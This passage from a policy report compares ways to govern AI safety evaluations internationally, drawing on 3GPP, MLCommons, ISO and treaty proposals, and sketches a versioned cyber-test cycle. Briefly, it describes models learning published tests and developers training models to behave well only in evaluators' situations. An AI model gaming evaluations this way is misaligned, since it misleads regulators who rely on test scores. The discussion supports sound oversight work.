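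Governments may not accept that. The European Commission lists particular editions of the standards that give companies a presumption of conformity with EU law. If it treated the test list the same way, each update would need a new decision before developers could rely on the update. A law could instead require a public authority to approve each update within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

Old versions of an AI standard would also have to expire. Resolution 65-1 says 6G proponents should be able to choose any version of the requirements still in force. This is fair to a company that spent years designing for an earlier version, but it could let an AI developer pick the easiest test. A better rule for AI would apply the current list to each new model and require developers to retest older models still on sale. If the list changed every six months, a model sold for a year would need one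 or two further tests.

3GPP's change requests are a useful model for updating the tests. Anyone who wanted to replace a test would have to name the version, explain what was wrong with it and describe the consequences of keeping it. The owner could freeze the list of tests before each round, so that every developer faced the same ones, and correct only serious errors until the next round.

#### What could go wrong

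Developers could train their models on published tests, even by accident, because training data from the web can include the tasks and their solutions. The model would then score well on those tasks but might do no better on new ones. A high score is especially misleading on a test of cheating, because a developer could teach a model to behave well in exactly the situations that evaluators use.

Keeping tasks secret reduces the risk that a model has learned the test, but does not remove it. When an outsider tests a closed model, the tasks usually pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could keep a copy. Evaluators would need an agreement that prevents this, or would have to treat each task as public after using it. Replacing a test of 299 situations twice a year would require 598 new situations a year. The test's owner could also mix old public tasks with new secret ones.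 If a model cheated in 0.5% of the public tasks and 5% of comparable secret ones, evaluators would have good reason to suspect that it had learned the public ones.

New tests also make scores harder to compare. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of runs on the old list of tasks and 2% on the new one. The model has not become worse, but it would now fail a limit of 1%. Testing older models on both lists would show how much harder the new one is. Someone would still have to decide whether to raise the limit, and a test owner could weaken the safety rule by raising it while appearing only to maintain the rule. Changes to the limits should therefore require government approval, even if experts choose the tasks.

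Frequent updates would favour companies with large standards teams. 3GPP can process hundreds of changes at one meeting because its working groups include many engineers from competing companies, who would notice if a rival tried to add a change that benefited itself. An AI working group made up of staff from three developers and one academic with little time to review changes would be much less likely to notice.

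#### MLCommons already uses numbered versions

MLCommons comes closest to running a test list of this kind. It published version 1.0 of its chatbot benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024 and version 1.1, which added French, two months later. Developers can practise on the prompts that MLCommons does not keep secret.

Most AILuminate grades compare a model's rate of bad replies with that of a group of reference models. MLCommons can make the grades stricter by choosing safer reference models, without negotiating a new number. However, a good grade shows only that a model did better than the reference models, which may not be safe enough. No major law requires developers to pass AILuminate, and MLCommons has not had to defend an update against a company that would lose sales because of it.

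## Proposals for an international route to AI safety standards

MLCommons can update AILuminate without asking any government. But if a test is used to determine which safeguards a developer needs, governments would have to agree on who runs it and whose results count. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, from copying 3GPP to creating a new organisation that audits whole countries.

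### Copying 3GPP

In *Achieving Global AI Governance*, a 2024 opinion piece for the *Global Policy Journal*, Bruno Galmar suggests that AI governance could follow the example of 3GPP if it has the same aim. He credits 3GPP with bringing standards bodies and companies together and getting one technology into use worldwide. Since the AI and mobile industries are closely connected, he suggests that 3GPP's seven regional partners could lead on particular technical standards. Galmar worked as a junior engineer on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005 and now teaches at a university in Taiwan.

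3GPP exists to make a technology work everywhere, while a safety evaluation sometimes gives a reason not to deploy one. 3GPP's procedures have no step at which members decide whether a technology is too harmful to deploy.

Galmar himself raises the most serious objection. He thinks that copying 3GPP, including its limited input from civil society, could cause new social problems. When 3G arrived, safety limits dealt with worries about radio waves, but he does not recall reading any document about the risks to society, and he now sees students with smartphone habits that did not exist 15 years ago. His answer to the objection is that AI governance has started differently, with risks and ethics near the centre of the discussion, although he finds that it still neglects addiction.

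A few more seats for civil society in 3GPP probably would not have prevented phone addiction, which owes more to apps than to radio specifications. In the more useful example of radio waves, the industry coped with a harm that outsiders had already identified, and an outside scientific body set the limit. A 3GPP for AI could write good test methods, but somebody else would have to tell it which harms to test for.

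### Using the standards bodies that already exist

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argues that nobody needs to design a new institution, because ISO and IEC already know how to bring experts to a consensus and spread the standards they agree on. He expects international standards to spread safer practices. He also expects them to help rival laboratories trust one another, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without revealing its research.

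Cihon sketches two standards. The first covers process and could begin as a checklist on which researchers write down, before starting a project, exactly what the system should do, how they have made it robust and how they will check it. Later versions could define levels of risk, set precautions for each level and require outside certification. The second would measure what AI systems can do in the same way everywhere. Cihon compares it with ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement. This second standard is close to a safety evaluation standard, and the comparison suggests that it would be sensible to agree on measurement before arguing about limits.

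Cihon acknowledges that companies have little reason to adopt standards that restrain them. His main counterexample is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying one site could cost more than $100,000. Companies paid because the certificate improved their standing with regulators. He also cites DuPont, which lobbied for a worldwide ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the United States regulated them, so that its foreign competitors would face the same restriction.

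ISO 14001 is weaker support than those numbers make it seem, because it certifies only that a company has a system for managing its effect on the environment, and a company with such a system can still pollute heavily. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also expects no market pressure for safety standards in basic research, which is too far from any sale. The DuPont case is more encouraging because it depends on one large market regulating first, which the EU has now done for AI.

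Cihon leaves the ITU aside because its scope has historically been narrower, and treats 5G partly as a warning that standards can become political. In 2018 the American government blocked a foreign takeover of the chip maker Qualcomm, partly because it feared China would gain influence over 5G standards. Cihon expected AI standards to become political too, and urged researchers to join the committees early. When he wrote, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Six years later, experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed still described OpenAI as largely absent from standards work.

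### Giving safety institutes a part in standards

If the developers don't take part, the committees need technical knowledge from elsewhere. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, proposes that AI safety institutes provide it. The institutes belong to governments, employ people who test frontier models, and can gather the views of domestic companies and researchers. SC 42's members are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI, so they depend on advisers, who often come from industry.

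Fort compares three possible memberships and rates each for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the US, UK and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
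| SC 42, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |

The ratings are Fort's own judgement. Interpretability seems an odd example for the group with the least expertise, because NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, which Fort also cites, lists it among the topics that still need basic scientific work.

China and others could reject standards from the small group of allies as a rich countries' project. Fort replies that the allies could write a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42, where other countries vote. Technology companies have used this route for years, and Adobe's PDF format became an ISO standard that way. But while everyone gains from being able to open the same document, a country that had no part in choosing a safety threshold gains much less from adopting it.

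Fort also points out that most institutes had no mandate to set standards and would need political support to get one. The Commerce Department has since given the American centre, CAISI, a mandate of sorts by telling it to help secure American dominance of AI standards. That makes American participation more likely, but a joint text with China less likely.

Fort prefers ISO and IEC to ITU for setting international AI safety standards. Critics say ITU's procedures are loose enough to let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have stopped taking part. But ISO and IEC typically revise standards only every five years and charge for most of them, while ITU Recommendations are free to download.

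### Certifying whole countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names ITU as an example of a body that sets standards for many countries, alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. ICAO and FATF also check whether governments have put their standards into practice, which ITU does not do for its mobile standards.

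*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases a proposal on that difference. ICAO audits how well each country supervises aviation. If the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fall badly short.

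Under one proposal, a new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for AI and certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A stricter version would certify only countries that write these trade restrictions into law. Governments often let violations pass because punishing them takes political effort, but under this version the punishment would be automatic unless someone made the effort to prevent it.

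The standards could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The compute threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Trager and colleagues cite the records of ICAO and FATF as successes. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. The fall in accidents is weak evidence that audits work, because aircraft and navigation improved enormously over those 75 years. The rise in compliance is good evidence that countries change their laws under this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show that money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues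 acknowledge is hard to measure.

The proposal faces two main objections. The great powers broadly share an interest in safe flights but compete in AI, and inspectors from an international body could leak a developer's secrets to its rivals. Trager and colleagues would protect those secrets by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, which the international auditors would examine without seeing the model. A country could also recommend a standard based on secret knowledge without explaining why. They suggest addressing the rivalry between powers by giving the leading AI countries more say in the organisation, or by starting with a club of allies. They do not claim that any of these measures removes the difficulty.

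Relying on national regulators to protect secrets makes the rivalry between the United States and China harder to manage. The United States would have to accept a Chinese regulator's word about a Chinese model, and China would have to accept an American regulator's word about an American one. In aviation, the United States checks other countries itself as well as relying on ICAO. It can also test Chinese models itself if they are open for anyone to download, but not if they are closed.

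Import bans would also be hard to apply to software, since a product's AI may run on a server in another country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting access to chips instead. An international agency, developed from the network of safety institutes, would monitor national rules, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms let developers train leading models with less computing power. Losing access to imported chips would also matter less to a country that makes its own.

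Later papers are more cautious about borrowing from other industries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that FATF's rules work through banks, while a company that owns its computers can train a model without an intermediary. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits aviation and shipping with combining standards, audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

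*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause a model's development. The proposals disagree widely on the amount of training computation at which strict oversight would begin, from 10²¹ operations in one to 10²⁵ in another, a factor of ten thousand.

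Unlike voluntary texts, certification would give countries a strong reason to adopt a standard. But Trager and colleagues assume that governments have already agreed on the minimum standards, so somebody still has to write the tests. A new organisation is unlikely soon, because the American government opposes global AI governance. Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review also think a new treaty is unlikely soon, and would strengthen existing bodies instead.

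### What 50 standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people in the field about what existing bodies can do. The interviewees included people who write standards at ISO and similar bodies, people at competing organisations, and people in governments and companies that use the standards. They chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. To keep the subject manageable, they limited the study to fairness in large language models. A model is unfair in this sense if, for example, it prefers applicants with typically male names for engineering jobs.

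The interviewees generally agreed that standards could help, and praised the formal bodies' reputation and procedures. One of the four difficulties they described was low adoption, because companies have little reason to follow a standard that mainly protects other people.

Differences in values were another obstacle. Standards committees settle disputes with technical arguments, but measurement cannot settle disagreements about what is fair. American practice includes a "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a sign of possible discrimination. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An existing ISO report avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy.

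SC 42 has 45 voting countries and 25 observers, but participation is uneven. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain. One interviewee said that well-paid company representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some large companies place staff on several national committees, which lets them influence several votes.

The fourth difficulty was that the technology changes quickly and is complex, and the complexity is as much of a problem as slow committees. Researchers developed many fairness methods for systems that sort people into categories, such as accepted and rejected, where a tester can compare rates between groups. A language model writes text, and other companies build products on it, so a tester may have no such rates to compare.

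Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal bodies, as happened when ISO tried to write the internet's standards and lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a newer and faster organisation. They reject this precedent for AI because companies wanted internet standards anyway, to let computers connect, but need outside pressure to adopt AI safety standards, which limit harm. ISO and IEC already have the government links and certification schemes that can supply that pressure. The same reasoning counts against Galmar's use of 3GPP.

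They think that even faster procedures at ISO and IEC would be too slow, and would weaken the consensus that gives those bodies' standards authority. They therefore recommend a division of labour. Formal bodies would write general rules for "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, while faster partners such as MLCommons and the safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" matters, including detailed tests of new models. An AI standard can call for testing for dangerous capabilities, but a second document has to specify which tests to use. A shipping container needs only one standard, because the dimensions and required strength are all a manufacturer needs to know.

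This plan moves some of the most important choices to organisations with fewer members and less formal procedures.

### What a study of fairness can show about catastrophic risk

Roberts and Ziosi say their case is not meant to represent AI standards as a whole. Their findings about committees should still apply to catastrophic risk, because the same bodies would follow the same schedules with many of the same people. Their finding about adoption should also apply, because in both cases much of the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

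The finding about values applies only in part. Hardly anyone thinks a model should help a stranger shut down a hospital's network, so preventing such misuse is a less controversial aim than fairness. People would still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for a useful model. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because many want to use AI for their own cyber operations.

The study is good evidence about who should write which document, but weak evidence about whether tests for dangerous capabilities would work, because it shows little about secrecy or rare events. Testers can publish most fairness tests, and unfair hiring leaves evidence in thousands of decisions. But a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to stay secret, and there may be no past disaster to compare its results with. Fairness also had years of research on older systems, so part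 of the field was settled enough to standardise. For dangerous capabilities, the settled part is much smaller and consists mostly of how to run and report a test.

### A 6G-style cycle for cyber evaluations

The following cycle is this report's own construction. It applies the 6G sequence to the question of how well a model can break into computer networks without human help. It combines Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour with Fort's idea of using the safety institutes.

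The result would determine which safeguards a model needs but would not certify the model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the UK institute that evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

| Step | Document | Who would write it | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The harms covered and the levels of capability | SC 42, with safety institutes advising their national standards bodies | Developers' own safety frameworks | Levels that mean the same at every company |
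| Requirements | The safeguards needed at each level | Governments, with independent scientific advice | Commitments that each developer writes for itself | Shared limits that developers do not negotiate |
| Evaluation guidelines | Test conditions and report format | SC 42 | NIST's draft advice on benchmarks; lessons from the institutes' joint exercises | A minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget |
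| Test list | The cyber ranges in use, with version numbers | Safety institutes | AISI's ranges | A way to show that two countries' secret ranges are equally hard |
| Submission | The developer's own results and an offer of access | The developer | Reports that developers publish with new models | A common template and a guaranteed testing period |
| Independent evaluation | A test report | Two safety institutes | Joint British and American tests | Acceptance of each other's results, above all between the US and China |
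| Decision | A public notice of the model's level | The authority in each market | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act | An American authority that can require safeguards |
| Revision | A new test list, with reasons for each change | Safety institutes, every six months | 3GPP's change requests; MLCommons' numbered versions | A mandate and a budget for replacing tests |

#### Levels and safeguards

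The framework could define three levels. A model at the lowest level cannot complete any listed range. A model at the middle level can break into a realistic network that nobody is watching, and one at the highest level can do so while a security team tries to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra would be at the middle level or above. No security team was watching Zero Energy, so the institutes would need a range with active defenders to determine which level it reaches.

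These levels use complete break-ins because a good score on an easier substitute can mislead. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model able to answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends first identifying the result that would persuade policymakers to act, then designing the test around it. A complete break-in on a realistic network is closer to such a result than a high score on a security quiz.

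Governments would then decide what each level requires. At the middle level, for instance, a developer might have to block attack requests, check the identity of customers who need fewer restrictions for security work, and protect the model's weights from theft. Developers could comment on cost and feasibility but would have no vote.

#### Running the tests

SC 42's guidelines would have to specify how many attempts a tester must make. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts. With 12 attempts, the number GPT-6.2 Astra made, the tester would miss such a model 54% of the time. If each attempt cost $50, the estimate for Astra's fastest run, 59 attempts would cost about $3,000, though failed ones might run longer and cost more.

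The developer would submit its own results before release and give the institutes a version of the model without safeguards for, say, six weeks. If the institutes did not finish in time, the model would be treated as one level higher until they did.

Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation that public bodies with security clearances should test for critical risks and that private auditors should handle frequent, less sensitive work. Here, the safety institutes would run the secret ranges, and accredited private laboratories could repeat older tests whenever a developer updated a model. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the second institute would often have to work from the first institute's records or under supervision at the developer's offices.

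AI safety evaluations would need a different rule from ITU-R's for conflicting results. ITU-R was right to reject EUHT when most evaluators found failures, but in a cyber test one confirmed break-in should outweigh any number of failed attempts. The second institute would first check the record for mistakes, such as the setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

#### Where agreement with China would be needed

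The United States and China would have to agree only on the texts that SC 42 writes. Each could keep its ranges secret and set its own safeguards. American officials would not automatically accept a Chinese test result, but the shared report format would help them judge how thorough the test had been.

If SC 42 began in January 2027 and kept to ISO's shortest schedule, it would finish in July 2028. In the meantime, the institutes could use the draft report format and publish a first test list.

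#### Replacing a test

The institutes could handle proposals for new ranges much as 3GPP handles change requests. When the best models always complete a range, the institutes would keep it on the list to test weaker developers' models and add a harder one. Zero Energy would need a harder successor before the institutes published the first list.
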